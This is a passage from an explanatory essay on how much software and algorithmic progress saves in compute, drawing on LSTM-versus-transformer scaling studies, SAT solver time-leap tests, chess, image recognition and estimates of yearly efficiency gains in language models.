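loss = 1.9 + A × C^(−α)

Here C is training compute, A is a constant, and 1.9 is an estimate of the loss that no model can avoid, because text is never fully predictable. The exponent α sets how fast the loss falls as compute grows. In a revised version of the paper, α is 0.093 for the modern transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM. To match the transformer's loss, the LSTM needs compute proportional to the transformer's compute raised to the power of 0.093/0.067, or about 1.39. Every tenfold increase in the transformer's compute therefore multiplies its saving over the LSTM by about 2.4.

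For most later improvements, the saving depended much less on the level of performance. Gundlach and colleagues built a "retro" transformer by undoing four changes that developers had made since 2017, including the way the model keeps track of word order. The modern version reached the same loss with 1.33 times less compute, and the two models' curves of loss against compute were almost parallel. The researchers had also estimated the gain from each change by reversing it on its own, and those gains multiplied together predicted a saving of 3.43 times. Reversing one change at a time can make each improvement look more valuable than it was. The researchers compared it to putting a Model T engine into a modern car, where it might work worse than it did in a Model T.

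Gundlach and colleagues found a second large gain that depends on scale, which comes from changing how compute is divided between bigger models and more data. Kaplan and colleagues had recommended spending most additional compute on bigger models. In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind, who trained the Chinchilla model, found that model size and data should grow together. Gundlach and colleagues calculated the effect of this change from published formulas and did not test it in training runs. Their equation gives a compute saving of only about 1.2 times at 10^20 FLOP, but about 7 times at 10^23 FLOP. The older rule wastes little compute at the scale where Kaplan and colleagues derived it, but wastes more as scale increases.

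Gundlach and colleagues then extended these results to 2 × 10^23 FLOP, which they took as the frontier of 2025. In the paper's first version, the total saving relative to an LSTM was a factor of 21,400. The switch to transformers contributed a factor of 846, the Chinchilla rule nearly 10, and everything else they counted about 2.5. Measured in orders of magnitude, the first two make up 91 per cent of the total.

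Apparent software progress therefore depends on the model used for comparison. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of modern transformers trained with more compute each year. All the models use mixture of experts, a design that activates only part of the model for each piece of text, and which they assume saves a constant factor of 2. The series seems to gain about 63 per cent a year in software efficiency when compared with an LSTM, but nothing after the first model when compared with an ordinary transformer. The software doesn't change after the first year, so the whole apparent gain comes from running it on more compute.

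### How far the extrapolation can be trusted

Epoch AI notes that the experiments covered only 10^13 to 10^18 FLOP, and that the LSTM runs stopped below 10^17. It calls extrapolating the results to 10^23 FLOP heroic, since the scale-dependence may itself change with scale. The extrapolation is even longer for LSTMs: if the saving is 20,000-fold, an LSTM would need 2 × 10^27 FLOP to match a transformer trained with 10^23, ten orders of magnitude more than the largest LSTM run in the experiments used.

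Small errors in the exponents can change the total greatly when extrapolated this far. The revised paper raises the saving at 10^15 FLOP from 6.3 to 7.9, but lowers the total for the 2023 frontier from 6,930 to 3,360. Gundlach and colleagues also varied the gap between the two exponents by 25 per cent in either direction. When they kept the measured loss at 10^16 FLOP fixed, the total ranged from 485 to 35,860. When they kept the constant A fixed instead, it ranged from 17 to 2.16 million. The transformer and the Chinchilla rule accounted for most of the gain in every case, so the evidence that the saving depends on scale is much stronger than the evidence for any particular total.

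Less careful tuning may also have hurt the LSTM's performance. Researchers have spent years learning how to scale transformers, but Gundlach and colleagues found very little comparable work on LSTMs. Turning off dropout, a technique that guards against memorising the training data, lowered one LSTM's loss from 6.5 to 5.9. The team acknowledges that better settings might narrow the gap or even change the slope.

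Earlier results on the slope were mixed. According to the paper's review, Droppo and Elibol (2021) found that transformers improved faster with scale than LSTMs on speech, while Bansal and colleagues (2022) found little difference between several designs, including a transformer-LSTM hybrid.

The figure of 21,400 could also be too low. If LSTMs eventually stop improving with more compute, as Xu's model suggests, no amount of compute would let them match today's transformers. But Xu's model fits only part of the small-scale data. It predicts that the two designs perform about equally well at that scale, whereas the transformer already had a clear advantage at 10^15 FLOP. Over the range measured so far, the results look more like two straight lines with different slopes than like an old algorithm that has stopped improving.

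### Gains that small models do not show

Henry Josephson and colleagues at XLab, a research group at the University of Chicago, had drawn a similar distinction a few months earlier. They called an improvement compute-independent if it helps both small and large models, and compute-dependent if it does little until a project uses a lot of compute. They reviewed the histories of several model families, then tested some of the best-known improvements on a scaled-down GPT-2 with about 165 million parameters.

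In *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, Josephson (2025) reported that three compute-independent improvements together gave a saving of about 3.5. They were layer normalisation, which keeps the numbers inside a network in a stable range, rotary embeddings, which encode word order, and FlashAttention, which makes better use of a chip's memory. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) reported that the compute-dependent improvements did nothing for the small model or made it slightly worse. One of them was multi-query attention, which reduces the memory a model needs. Its inventor tested it in 2019 mainly on models too small for memory to be a problem, and its value became clear only as models grew.

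Josephson credits the transformer with a 10- to 50-fold saving at large scale, and estimates that compute-dependent advances account for perhaps 99 per cent of the cumulative gain. This is weaker evidence than the LSTM experiment, because his team tested only one size of model and took the large-scale figures from other people's work. An improvement that fails to help at 165 million parameters will not necessarily help at 100 billion. The figure of 3.5 may also be too high as a count of operations because, as Gundlach and colleagues point out, FlashAttention saves time and energy but leaves the number of operations unchanged.

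Later work suggests that more gains depend on scale than the two Gundlach and colleagues identified. They had assigned mixture of experts a constant saving of 2, but Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) cites two studies that found its saving grows with compute. The studies disagree about the size, with one estimating a saving of 7 at 10^22 FLOP and the other a saving of 20 at 10^20.

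### What a poor project gains

If the same software helps more on a bigger machine, a time traveller's advantage depends on the computers available on arrival. Forethought recalculates the 21,400-fold total saving from 2017 to 2025 for a project that never uses more than 10^18 FLOP, and finds that the same software gives a 155-fold saving, more than a hundred times smaller. That is still a large gain, and nearly all of it comes from the switch to transformers.

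Even if two projects shared the same software, the one with more compute would gain more from it. Suppose one project has 10^15 FLOP and another has 3 × 10^16, and both replace their LSTMs with transformers. Matching their new performance with LSTMs would take 6.3 × 10^15 FLOP for the first project and 7.8 × 10^17 for the second. Measured in LSTM compute, the richer project's lead grows from 30 times to about 124 times. This takes some extrapolation, since 7.8 × 10^17 FLOP is almost an order of magnitude above the limit of the LSTM runs, but far less than the estimates for 10^23 FLOP require.

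"Poor" here means having little compute in absolute terms. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model with 2.8 million chip-hours, while Meta used 30.8 million hours on more powerful chips for the largest Llama 3.1 model. Josephson notes that DeepSeek's most effective techniques were still compute-dependent. Even with far less compute than Meta for this run, DeepSeek had enough to benefit from them.

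Better training data may help projects with little compute more than those with a lot. *pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026) describes an experiment that combined model designs published between 2019 and 2025 with public text datasets from the same years. With 10^19 FLOP, newer data gave a 12-fold saving and newer models a 3.7-fold saving. All the designs were transformers, so the comparison leaves out the largest change in the LSTM experiment. According to the accompanying discussion, the main contribution of research on models was "making larger amounts of compute usable in the first place", which is very close to what Xu had proposed.

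The same discussion suggests that the gain from data could shrink as models grow. A small model has little capacity and benefits from carefully selected text, while a large one can also learn from a lot of mediocre text. Strict filtering may even hurt a large model, because it leaves so little text that the model has to train on it repeatedly. Forethought cites a study claiming that, with enough compute, no filtering is best. But nobody has run the 2019-to-2025 experiment at the scale of a leading laboratory, and Epoch AI thinks better data is the more likely explanation for recent progress that came without much growth in training compute. At 10^19 FLOP, a developer in 2019 would probably have gained more from the training data of 2025 than from its model designs.

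## Do other games and problems give a similar figure?

Christiano's factor of 50 comes from one board game. Researchers have measured software progress in several other areas, and one group ran almost exactly his thought experiment on a different kind of problem.

### Twenty years of SAT solvers

Boolean satisfiability, or SAT, is the problem of deciding whether a logical formula can be made true by setting each of its variables to true or false. *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving* (Fichte, Hecher and Szeider, 2020) compared new solvers, from 2016 and 2019, on a 1999 Pentium III computer with old solvers, from 1996 to 2003, on a 2019 Xeon server. Every solver tried the same 200 problems, with 15 minutes for each. Each had 512 megabytes of memory, about as much as Intel machines had around 2002, which largely removes the concern Christiano had about memory in chess.

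The researchers also ran each solver on a machine of its own generation. These are the numbers of problems solved:

| Solver | Year | On the 1999 machine | On the 2019 machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grasp | 1996 | 73 | 76 |
| zChaff | 2001 | 48 | 71 |
| siege | 2003 | 37 | 93 |
| Glucose | 2016 | 106 | 188 |
| CaDiCaL | 2019 | 98 | 190 |
| MapleSat19 | 2019 | 77 | 195 |

The new solvers averaged 94 problems on the old machine, and the old solvers averaged 80 on the new one. Each group solved 124 problems in total, counting every problem that at least one of its solvers solved. Fichte and colleagues concluded that better algorithms had mattered at least as much as better hardware.

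They did not give a compute saving, but the tie implies one. If new software on the old machine does as well as old software on the new machine, the software saves about as much compute as the new machine adds. The new processor's clock ran 6.4 times as fast, and a modern chip also does more in each clock tick. In hippke's chess benchmarks, an AMD chip searched four to nine times as many positions per tick as two early Pentiums. If the same held for SAT, the software would save a factor of about 26 to 56. This is a crude estimate, because the chess benchmarks used different chips and SAT solvers depend heavily on memory, but it is in the same range as the figure for chess.

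The saving depends on scale in SAT as well. Old solvers on the old machine solved an average of 53 problems. New software alone adds 41, new hardware alone adds 27, and the two together add 138. MapleSat19 won the main SAT competition of 2019 and is 23 years newer than Grasp, yet it solved only four more problems than Grasp on the 1999 machine. On the 2019 machine it solved 119 more. Fichte and colleagues could not fully explain why it did so poorly on the old machine, but they suspected that its developers had tuned it for modern hardware.

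A time traveller who arrived in 1999 would have competed with Grasp, since zChaff and siege did not exist yet. With Glucose, the traveller could have solved 106 problems to Grasp's 73. Twenty years of hardware progress would have raised Grasp's total only to 76, so a machine from 2019 would not have closed the gap. With MapleSat19, however, the traveller would have had almost no advantage.

The researchers acknowledge that their choice of problems limits how far these results generalise. They rejected one collection because modern solvers finished almost all of it within a second, and they avoided recent competition problems because many were too large for the old machine. A set with larger problems would probably have favoured the new solvers on new hardware and shown little about the old machine.

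### Slower and faster records

*Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (Grace, 2013), an earlier survey that was broader but less controlled, collected records for SAT, board games, the factoring of large numbers, physics simulations, operations research and machine learning. Grace mostly estimated software's contribution by subtracting what hardware had probably contributed from the total improvement. She found that in many of these areas software had contributed 50 to 100 per cent as much as hardware, usually in small steps that form a fairly smooth curve over time. AI Impacts' *Trends in algorithmic progress* (2017) repeated the estimate "with low confidence".

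Chess programs had gained about 50 Elo points a year over four decades, and Grace attributed roughly half of this to hardware. At that rate, software would have added about 500 points in twenty years. She cites an older estimate that a program needs six times the speed to look one level deeper, which was worth about 200 points for the programs of the 1970s, and a rule of thumb from chess forums that doubling the speed is worth 60 points. The 500 points equal a compute saving of about 90 times by the first estimate and about 320 times by the second. Both are above Christiano's figure, but they average over many levels of play, while his applies to the level of 1995.

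Go programs improved by about one stone a year over three decades. A stone is an extra move that the weaker player receives at the start as a handicap. Doubling a program's compute added around 100 Elo points, with diminishing returns, and Grace again attributed about half of the progress to hardware. Progress was uneven from year to year. In a contest between programs and young human players, the handicap that the best program needed fell from 17 stones to 13 in a single year, and at another point it did not change for three years.

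SAT competitions provide a cleaner measurement, because the organisers reused some problems and kept the same hardware in 2007 and 2009. The best time on a repeated problem fell by a quarter on average over those two years, or about 13 per cent a year. At that pace, solving would be 18 times faster after twenty years. Times fell by 59 per cent in the next two years, though the organisers had changed the machines. Across both periods, harder problems saw larger gains: those that had taken more than 100 seconds became 24 per cent quicker to solve each year, compared with 9 per cent for those that had taken less than a second.

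Two other areas improved much faster. One is mixed-integer programming, in which a program looks for the best plan when some quantities must be whole numbers. Robert Bixby, who ran the software company Gurobi, tested 21 years of commercial solvers on 1,892 practical problems, using the same hardware throughout. Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, plotted his results and found that speed had doubled every 13 months with surprising regularity, for a total gain of about 700,000 times. They point out that Bixby had a commercial reason to show large gains. But he stopped each search after 30,000 seconds, which made the older solvers look faster than they were, so the total is conservative.

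The other case is the simulation of spin systems, simplified models of magnetic materials. Grace quotes a report's claim that algorithms made these simulations ten million times faster between 1970 and 1995, on top of a thousandfold gain from hardware. The report argued for more spending on large simulations, and she warns that its examples were probably chosen to show progress.

### Neural networks since 2012

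Hernandez and Brown, then at OpenAI, measured how much compute it takes to train a neural network to the level of AlexNet. AlexNet's 2012 result on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, set off the modern wave of interest in neural networks. They trained newer designs from scratch and counted the FLOP each one used to match AlexNet, which had the right label among its five best guesses 79.1 per cent of the time.

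EfficientNet, from 2019, needed 44 times less compute than AlexNet to reach AlexNet's accuracy. It went through the training images 4 times instead of 90, and each pass took half as much compute. The gain built up over a series of designs, starting with GoogLeNet, which needed 4.3 times less compute than AlexNet. One design, VGG-11, used more compute than AlexNet to reach the same accuracy, though it eventually became more accurate.

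The result is somewhat sensitive to the details of training. AlexNet had reached 78.8 per cent after 62 passes, and if its developers had stopped there, the saving would have been 30-fold. For many of the newer networks, a smoother learning-rate schedule raised the measured efficiency by a factor of two to four. The choice of performance level mattered less than it does in chess. The compute needed to match the accuracy of ResNet-50, a better network from 2015, halved every 17 months, compared with every 16 months for AlexNet's accuracy.

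Hernandez and Brown found faster rates elsewhere, over shorter periods. In translation from English to French, the transformer matched a system from three years earlier with 61 times less training compute. AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for Go, chess and shogi, came about a year after AlphaGo Zero and matched it with 8 times less compute. They calculated the figure of 8 from AlphaZero's whole training run, which used 4.4 times less compute than its predecessor's, and the fact that it had already drawn level after 390,000 of its 700,000 steps.

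OpenAI Five played the video game Dota 2. Two months after its main match, OpenAI trained a new version to the same skill with a fifth of the compute. Part of this saving came from learning only the final version of the game's rules, rather than from better algorithms. During the original ten months of training, the game's publisher had changed the rules about every two weeks.

The table below extends each average rate to twenty years. The figures for chess and SAT refer to the compute used to play or to solve problems, while those for neural networks refer to training compute.

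| Domain | Span measured | Compute saving | Factor per year | Saving over twenty years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess, at the 1995 champion's level | about 20 years | about 50 | 1.2 | about 50 (measured) |
| SAT, time-leap contest | about 20 years | 26 to 56, inferred from chip speeds | 1.2 | 26 to 56 (inferred) |
| SAT, repeated competition problems | 2 years | 1.3 | 1.15 | 18 (extrapolated) |
| Mixed-integer programming | 21 years | about 700,000 | 1.9 | about 360,000 (within the measured span) |
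| Spin-system simulations | 25 years | 10 million | 1.9 | about 400,000 (within the measured span) |
| Image recognition, at AlexNet's level | 7 years | 44 | 1.7 | about 33,000 (extrapolated) |
| Translation | 3 years | 61 | 3.9 | about 10^12 (extrapolated) |
| Go, AlphaGo Zero to AlphaZero | about 1 year | 8 | 8 | about 10^18 (extrapolated) |
| Dota 2 | 2 months | 5 | about 16,000 | about 10^84 (extrapolated) |

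The last three extrapolations are useless as forecasts. The one for Dota 2 is larger than the usual estimates of the number of atoms in the observable universe. Hernandez and Brown put the Go and Dota 2 results in a separate category because each came from one research group over a short time rather than from a large scientific community.

Even the longer records differ by a factor of thousands, partly because small differences in the yearly rate compound. They differ less when software's gain is measured against hardware's over the same period. In orders of magnitude, software gained 2.3 times as much as hardware in spin systems and 1.8 times as much in mixed-integer programming. In image recognition it gained 1.6 times as much, if hardware kept to the original pace of Moore's law, the trend towards more components on each chip. The two gained about equally in the SAT contest. For chess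 at the 1995 level, software gained less than 0.6 times as much as hardware. Chess is near the bottom of Grace's range, and the fastest areas are well above the top.

### How much strength came from compute?

Another way to divide the credit between software and computing power is to compare many programs by strength and computing power. Thompson, Ge and Manso did this in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (2022) for chess programs from 1957 to 2019 and Go programs since 1990. Differences in computing power explained 88 per cent of the variation in strength among chess programs and 49 per cent among Go programs. Ten times as much computing power went with 242 more Elo points in chess and 246 more in Go. They also found that steady improvement in weather forecasting, protein folding and oil exploration had required exponential growth in computing power.

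The 88 per cent attributed to computing power includes some of the improvement in software. Programs with more computing power were usually also newer, so a comparison that includes only computing power attributes some of the effect of better software to it. Thompson and colleagues acknowledge that their share for computing power implicitly includes the algorithm changes needed to use it.

In their averages for chess, ratings rose by 37.6 points a year while computing power grew by 38 per cent a year. At 242 points for each factor of ten, the extra computing power would account for about 34 points a year and leave fewer than 4 for software. Over twenty years, software would have added about 75 points, equivalent to only a doubling of computing power. Christiano's comparison of two programs gave a 50-fold saving in computing power, so the correlation with computing power must include much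 of the improvement that came from software.

Thompson and colleagues give two other reasons for their causal reading. Engineers in these fields have run experiments in which more computing power improved the results, and organisations have paid for ever larger machines because they expected a benefit. These are good reasons to think that computing power helps, but they don't show how well the old programs would have used it.

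Go also shows that better play can come from moving compute out of the game and into training. A reader commenting on *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?* reported that KataGo, an open-source Go program built around a neural network, held a rank of 5 dan on a popular server while using a single processor core and simulating only one continuation per move. Older programs, by the reader's account, could not reach that level even on large clusters. The reader credited this mainly to new hardware, which had made it practical to train such networks. Measured by the compute used during play, the saving over older programs might be unlimited, but it would depend on the kind of prior computation that Christiano wanted to leave out of his chess comparison.

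### Is chess a biased choice?

A critic in the same discussion thought Christiano's choice of problem had largely determined his result. The critic argued that chess has an unusually long record because progress was unusually slow, and that the smoothness of the record reflects the same selection bias. For some problems, a single paper cut the compute needed by 20 orders of magnitude or made an impossible task easy. For others, people knew a good method from the early days of computing, and nearly all later improvement came from hardware. The chess result is weak evidence about transformative AI unless someone gives a reason to expect the two to be similar.

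Christiano asked whether the critic also expected chess to be unrelated to SAT and factoring. He knew of very few sudden collapses in problems that people cared about, because the breakthroughs had generally come before the problems mattered. He agreed that domains differ, and that work on board games began early because they had an obvious starting point. He saw these differences as a reason to study several domains. He argued that someone who learns the facts about many domains will usually predict a new one better than someone who dismisses each as unrepresentative.

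Results from SAT partly support the critic. Many solvers of the 1990s tried values and backtracked when those values failed. Newer ones use clause learning, which turns each failure into a rule that stops the solver from repeating the mistake. The computer scientist Donald Knuth wrote solvers of both kinds in a uniform style, and Fichte and colleagues tested them on the 2019 machine. His backtracking solver finished 4 of the 200 problems, and his clause-learning solver finished 98. When a separate program simplified the formulas first, the gap narrowed to 45 versus 104.

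Grace reports a more extreme case from records collected by João Marques-Silva, a SAT researcher. One formula took 1,805 seconds to solve in 1994 and 0.11 seconds in 1996, a speed-up of about 16,000 times in two years. Marques-Silva had picked his examples to show fast progress, and the hardware is unknown. Another formula on the same list was still unsolved in 2001. A single idea can make some instances of a problem much faster to solve and leave others unsolved, so the average speed-up over a broad set is smaller than the best examples suggest.

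The first SAT competition took place around 1992, so at least researchers already cared about the problem. This case is therefore a partial counterexample to Christiano's claim that such breakthroughs come before the problem matters.

Mixed-integer programming counts against the critic, because evidently a field with a long history can still progress quickly. Its record is as long as the one in Christiano's chess comparison, and companies paid for better solvers throughout, yet solver speed still nearly doubled every year. However, this case probably has its own selection bias, since Grace notes that it attracted attention after the fact because it had improved so much.

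She expected selection to exaggerate software progress in general, while the critic thought selection had understated it. People report on areas that are improving quickly, and easily measured qualities may improve faster than others. She therefore gave more weight to competitions than to retrospective surveys, and to problems chosen before the progress occurred. By that standard, the modest rate from the SAT competitions deserves more trust than the records for spin systems, although it covers only a few years.

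### Why young fields improve faster

Christiano's twenty-year period in chess began when chess programs were already more than forty years old. The neural-network records begin when a new system first succeeded, and such systems are often wasteful because their developers want to show that something is possible before they make it efficient. The Dota 2 rerun is an extreme case, since the same laboratory could skip most of the unnecessary steps in its first attempt.

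A reader made a stronger version of this point in response to *The Colliding Exponentials of AI*, a forum post that extrapolated the rate from image recognition to 2030. The reader argued that once someone has solved a task, others know what a good solution looks like and can reach it with far less compute, but that these savings do not carry over to unsolved tasks. The post had predicted a general saving of 100 to 1,000 times by 2030, and after the exchange its author decided to put less weight on algorithmic progress.

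The objection is only partly right about image recognition. Hernandez and Brown attribute most of the 44-fold gain to techniques that do not depend much on the task, such as keeping the numbers inside a network in a stable range and adding shortcuts between its layers. But they acknowledge that these techniques might help only a little on some tasks, including certain kinds of reasoning.

Short records also tend to begin and end at a success. When a researcher compares two famous systems a year apart, the average leaves out the slower years before and after, which a twenty-year record has to include. For example, a record ending in 2004 would have missed the stall that Grace describes in one class of linear programming problems. Algorithms had made these problems 3,300 times faster to solve by 2004, but brought little further speed-up between 2004 and 2011.

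Young fields can also increase their workforce and budgets much faster. Private investment in AI start-ups rose from $7 billion in 2012 to $40 billion in 2018, and Hernandez and Brown thought growing investment had probably been important in keeping up the pace. They cite an economic study which found that doubling the density of components on computer chips every two years takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. A field that has to multiply its staff just to hold its pace will slow down when it runs out of people to hire. For this reason, 33,000 times is probably too high a forecast for twenty years of image recognition, although mixed-integer programming shows that such a pace can last.

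The measured rates may also be too low, because they start only once a system has reached the level in question and so leave out all the progress that made the level reachable. Hernandez and Brown imagine scaling up DQN, a 2013 program that learned to play Atari video games, until it played Go as well as AlphaGo. They guess that this could easily have taken at least 1,000 times as much compute as AlphaGo used. If the comparison goes back further, to trying every possibility, the saving becomes astronomical. In such cases they recommend looking at the whole curve of performance against compute, because a single ratio might not mean much.

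## What would twenty years of progress be worth in language models?

Researchers can't directly measure twenty years of progress in language models. GPT-2, the OpenAI model that first wrote passable paragraphs, dates from 2019, and even one of the longer datasets that researchers use begins only in 2012. They instead estimate how much the training compute needed for a fixed ability falls in a single year. A twenty-year figure requires raising that yearly factor to the twentieth power, which compounds any error in it.

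### Two ways to measure a year of progress

In the simpler method, a researcher picks a level of performance, finds each model that reached it with less training compute than any earlier model, and draws a line through these models on a graph of compute against time. The slope of the line shows how much the required compute falls each year.

In *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) estimated how fast the training compute needed to reach a given score fell for models from 2023 to 2025. He took training compute from Epoch AI's estimates and scores from an index that the company Artificial Analysis compiles from several tests. He calculated a rate for each score level, and the median was a factor of 16 a year. The 60 in the title is an average across score levels, which Scher weighted by his own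 judgement. For the following year he expected a factor of about 20, with an 80 per cent interval from 2 to 200.

Such lines often rest on a handful of models. In an extreme case given by Epoch AI, GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well, and used around a fifth of the training compute. Extrapolating from those two models would give a fivefold saving every month, or a factor of 5^12 (244 million) a year. The estimated rate also depends on the score chosen. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2022) found that the compute needed for 60 per cent accuracy in image recognition halved every 7.7 months, while the compute needed for 88 per cent halved every 0.67 months, which implies a factor of about 250,000 a year.

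The other method fits one statistical model to many AI models at once. Suppose that a tenfold increase in compute raises performance by b among models from the same period, and that performance rises by g from one period to the next among models with equal compute. The newer software is then worth as much as extra compute by a factor of

10^(g/b)

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, applied this to 809 models from October 2022 to March 2025. They converted scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice test, to log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of right answers to wrong ones. Ten times the compute added 0.79 to the log-odds, and the last period was 0.69 above the first. The compute saving was therefore a factor of 10^(0.69/0.79), or about 7.5. The midpoints of the two periods are about 1.6 years apart, so the rate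 is about 3.5 times a year.

The best-known estimate comes from a 2024 study by Anson Ho and colleagues, who fitted a model to data on 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. They assumed that better software acts like extra parameters and training data, both growing by a steady percentage each year, and looked for the growth rates that best explained how well the language models predicted text. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) reports their finding that the required compute halved every 8.4 months, with a 95 per cent interval from 4.5 to 14.3 months. That is a factor of 2.7 a year, usually rounded to 3, with an interval from 1.8 to 6.3. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a 2024 study for a range of 2 to 6. A later calculation with updated data widened the interval to between 1.5 and 64.

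Tests of language models wear out quickly, because old models fail the hard ones completely and new models get nearly everything right on the easy ones. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, joined 38 tests into one scale so that they could compare models across many years. They gave each model a capability C, and each test a difficulty D and a slope α, and assumed that

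score = σ(α(C − D))

where σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 100 per cent. A model scores 50 per cent on a test whose difficulty equals its capability. They then chose the values that best fitted 1,324 scores from 179 models. Their main estimate of software progress on this scale was a factor of 6 a year, though two other ways of analysing the data gave 10 and 20.

Most of the figures below come from a table that Epoch AI published in February 2026.

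| Estimate | Method | Factor per year | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and others, 2024 | statistical model | 3 | 1.5 to 64 (95%) |
| Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025 | statistical model | 3 | 2 to 40 (95%) |
| Mertens and colleagues, shared progress only | statistical model | about 3.5 | not given |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | statistical model | 6 | 2 to 50 (95%, across model families) |
| Scher, 2025 | fixed scores | 16 (median) | 2 to 200 (80%, around his expectation of 20) |
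| Anson Ho's best guess, February 2026 | judgement | 10 | 2 to 50 (80%) |

The statistical models have a weakness too. Anson Ho, who wrote the Epoch AI post, concedes that one of his papers assumed every laboratory had equally good software at any given time. Parker Whitfill argued that this could bias the result in either direction, and that the true rate might be as much as nine times slower. For example, if the laboratories with the best software also have the most compute, the estimated effect of compute will include some of the effect of software.

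Mertens and colleagues avoid part of this problem by estimating a separate effect for each large developer. However, the shared gain they found was less steady than a yearly rate suggests. All of it came between the first and second periods, with none between the second and third. When they looked only at the ten major developers, the shared saving fell to about 2.2 and was too uncertain to distinguish from no gain.

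Ho's guess of 10 is higher than most of the statistical estimates because he includes post-training, in which developers train a model that has already learned to predict text to follow instructions or reason through problems. Developers publish little about the compute they spend on this stage, so the other estimates capture it poorly. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) reaches nearly the same total as Ho by multiplying a factor of 3 from pre-training by another 3 from post-training. But the second 3 is an informal estimate from the AI company Anthropic, which gave no reasoning for it, so the agreement adds little support for his guess. Ho also compares GPT-3 with OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, which used about as much training compute and does far better on a standard test of knowledge. That comparison implies a factor of 2 to 5 a year.

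No later work has settled the matter. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, September 2026), a survey of the evidence, still relies on these estimates and warns that the compute figures for models since 2024 are uncertain. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), written mostly by people at Google DeepMind, uses a range of 3 to 6.

Some of the apparent agreement comes from comparing different quantities. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* compares Epoch AI's halving time of 8 months for training compute, a guess of 6 months by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and an estimate of 7.5 months based on the price of running models. There is good evidence for a factor of "several times a year" in recent years, but not enough to tell whether that factor is 3 or 10.

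### Twenty years at a constant rate

The difference between rates of 3 and 10 is modest over one year. The next table extends each rate to twenty years and applies the saving to a training run of 10^26 FLOP. The first row uses Christiano's saving for chess.

| Factor per year | Saving over twenty years | Compute needed to match a run of 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 (chess) | 50 | 2 × 10^24 FLOP |
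| 3 | 3.5 × 10^9 | 3 × 10^16 FLOP |
| 6 | 4 × 10^15 | 3 × 10^10 FLOP |
| 10 | 10^20 | 10^6 FLOP |
| 16 | 10^24 | about 80 operations |

A leading AI chip can perform about 10^15 operations a second. After twenty years of software progress at the chess rate, a thousand such chips would need about 23 days to match the original run. If progress were a factor of 3 a year, one chip would need half a minute.

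The lower rows are impossible because no software can train a leading model with less compute than GPT-2, a small, outdated model, needs to write a sentence. GPT-2 has 1.5 billion parameters, and a model uses about two operations per parameter to process one piece of text, typically a word or part of a word. The 3 × 10^10 operations in the third row would let GPT-2 write about nine such pieces. The million operations in the row below would not be enough to use each of its parameters once.

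Even the factor of 3 looks doubtful over twenty years. Under the Chinchilla rule, a developer should train on about 20 tokens of text per parameter. A run of 10^26 FLOP then produces a model with about 900 billion parameters, and a run of 3 × 10^16 FLOP produces one with about 16 million. The small model would take up about 30 megabytes, which seems too little to hold the knowledge stored in the large one, although future software need not follow the Chinchilla rule or resemble today's models.

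Efficiency gains for any fixed ability must therefore slow down at some point, and the yearly estimates don't show when. It may also be wrong to multiply these estimates together. If developers make models ten times more efficient at mathematics one year and at programming the next, a test that emphasises whatever has just improved will show a factor of 10 in both years, even though models have not become 100 times more efficient at either.

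Another problem is that researchers made the past gains while their compute was growing. Some of those gains depended on scale and would have been smaller on the old machines. Researchers also needed compute to make the discoveries. In the discussion under *Algorithmic Improvement Is Probably Faster Than Scaling Now*, a participant objected that "time-travel results" like Christiano's do not separate the effect of cheaper compute from that of better thinking. The participant argued that researchers with a fixed amount of compute would have missed most of the good ideas, because they could not have done the trial and error behind them. This objection does not affect a traveller who arrives with the finished software, but it matters to anyone who thinks clever people or machines could produce twenty years of progress by thinking alone.

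Genewein and colleagues extrapolate more cautiously. They multiply yearly factors of 1.5 for better hardware, 2.5 for higher spending and 3 for better algorithms, and round the product down to 10, so effective compute would grow by a factor of 10 billion over a decade. They warn that with exponential growth the margins of error widen so quickly that a median forecast may be of little use. The 80 per cent interval around Anson Ho's best guess, for example, runs from a factor of 2 a year to a factor of 50. Over twenty years, the low end compounds to about a million and the high end to about 10^34.

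### How much room is left

A more promising approach is to ask how efficient learning could ever become. We know it can be at least as efficient as it is in the human brain. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) assumes that a brain does the equivalent of 10^15 floating-point operations (FLOP) a second. Thirty years is about 10^9 seconds, so a person's learning up to that age takes about 10^24 FLOP.

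By this estimate, a training run of 10^26 FLOP uses as much compute as a hundred human lifetimes of learning. If software improved by a factor of 3 a year, the same training would take one lifetime of compute after a little over four years, and half a minute of one brain's compute after twenty. The chess saving would reduce the run to about two lifetimes.

Davidson and Houlden wanted to know how far software could still improve once AI systems had taken over AI research completely, because their model of accelerating progress needs a ceiling. They supposed that developers would train the first such system with 10^28 FLOP, four orders of magnitude more than a human lifetime. Because both numbers are uncertain, they widened the gap to between two and six orders of magnitude. They then listed ways in which a learner could become more efficient than a person:

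| Source of further efficiency | Factor |
|---|---|
| Much more data for each connection in the network | 10 to 100,000 |
| Studying only relevant material | 3 to 10 |
| Better teaching material | 3 to 300 |
| Escaping the brain's physical constraints | 3 to 100 |
| Extending the differences between ordinary and gifted people | 3 to 10 |
| A better learning algorithm than evolution found | 3 to 30 |
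| Direct communication between copies | 3 to 10 |

The brain's physical constraints include slow signals and synapses (connections between brain cells) that can adjust only to nearby activity. An artificial network can update all its connections at once in response to a single error.

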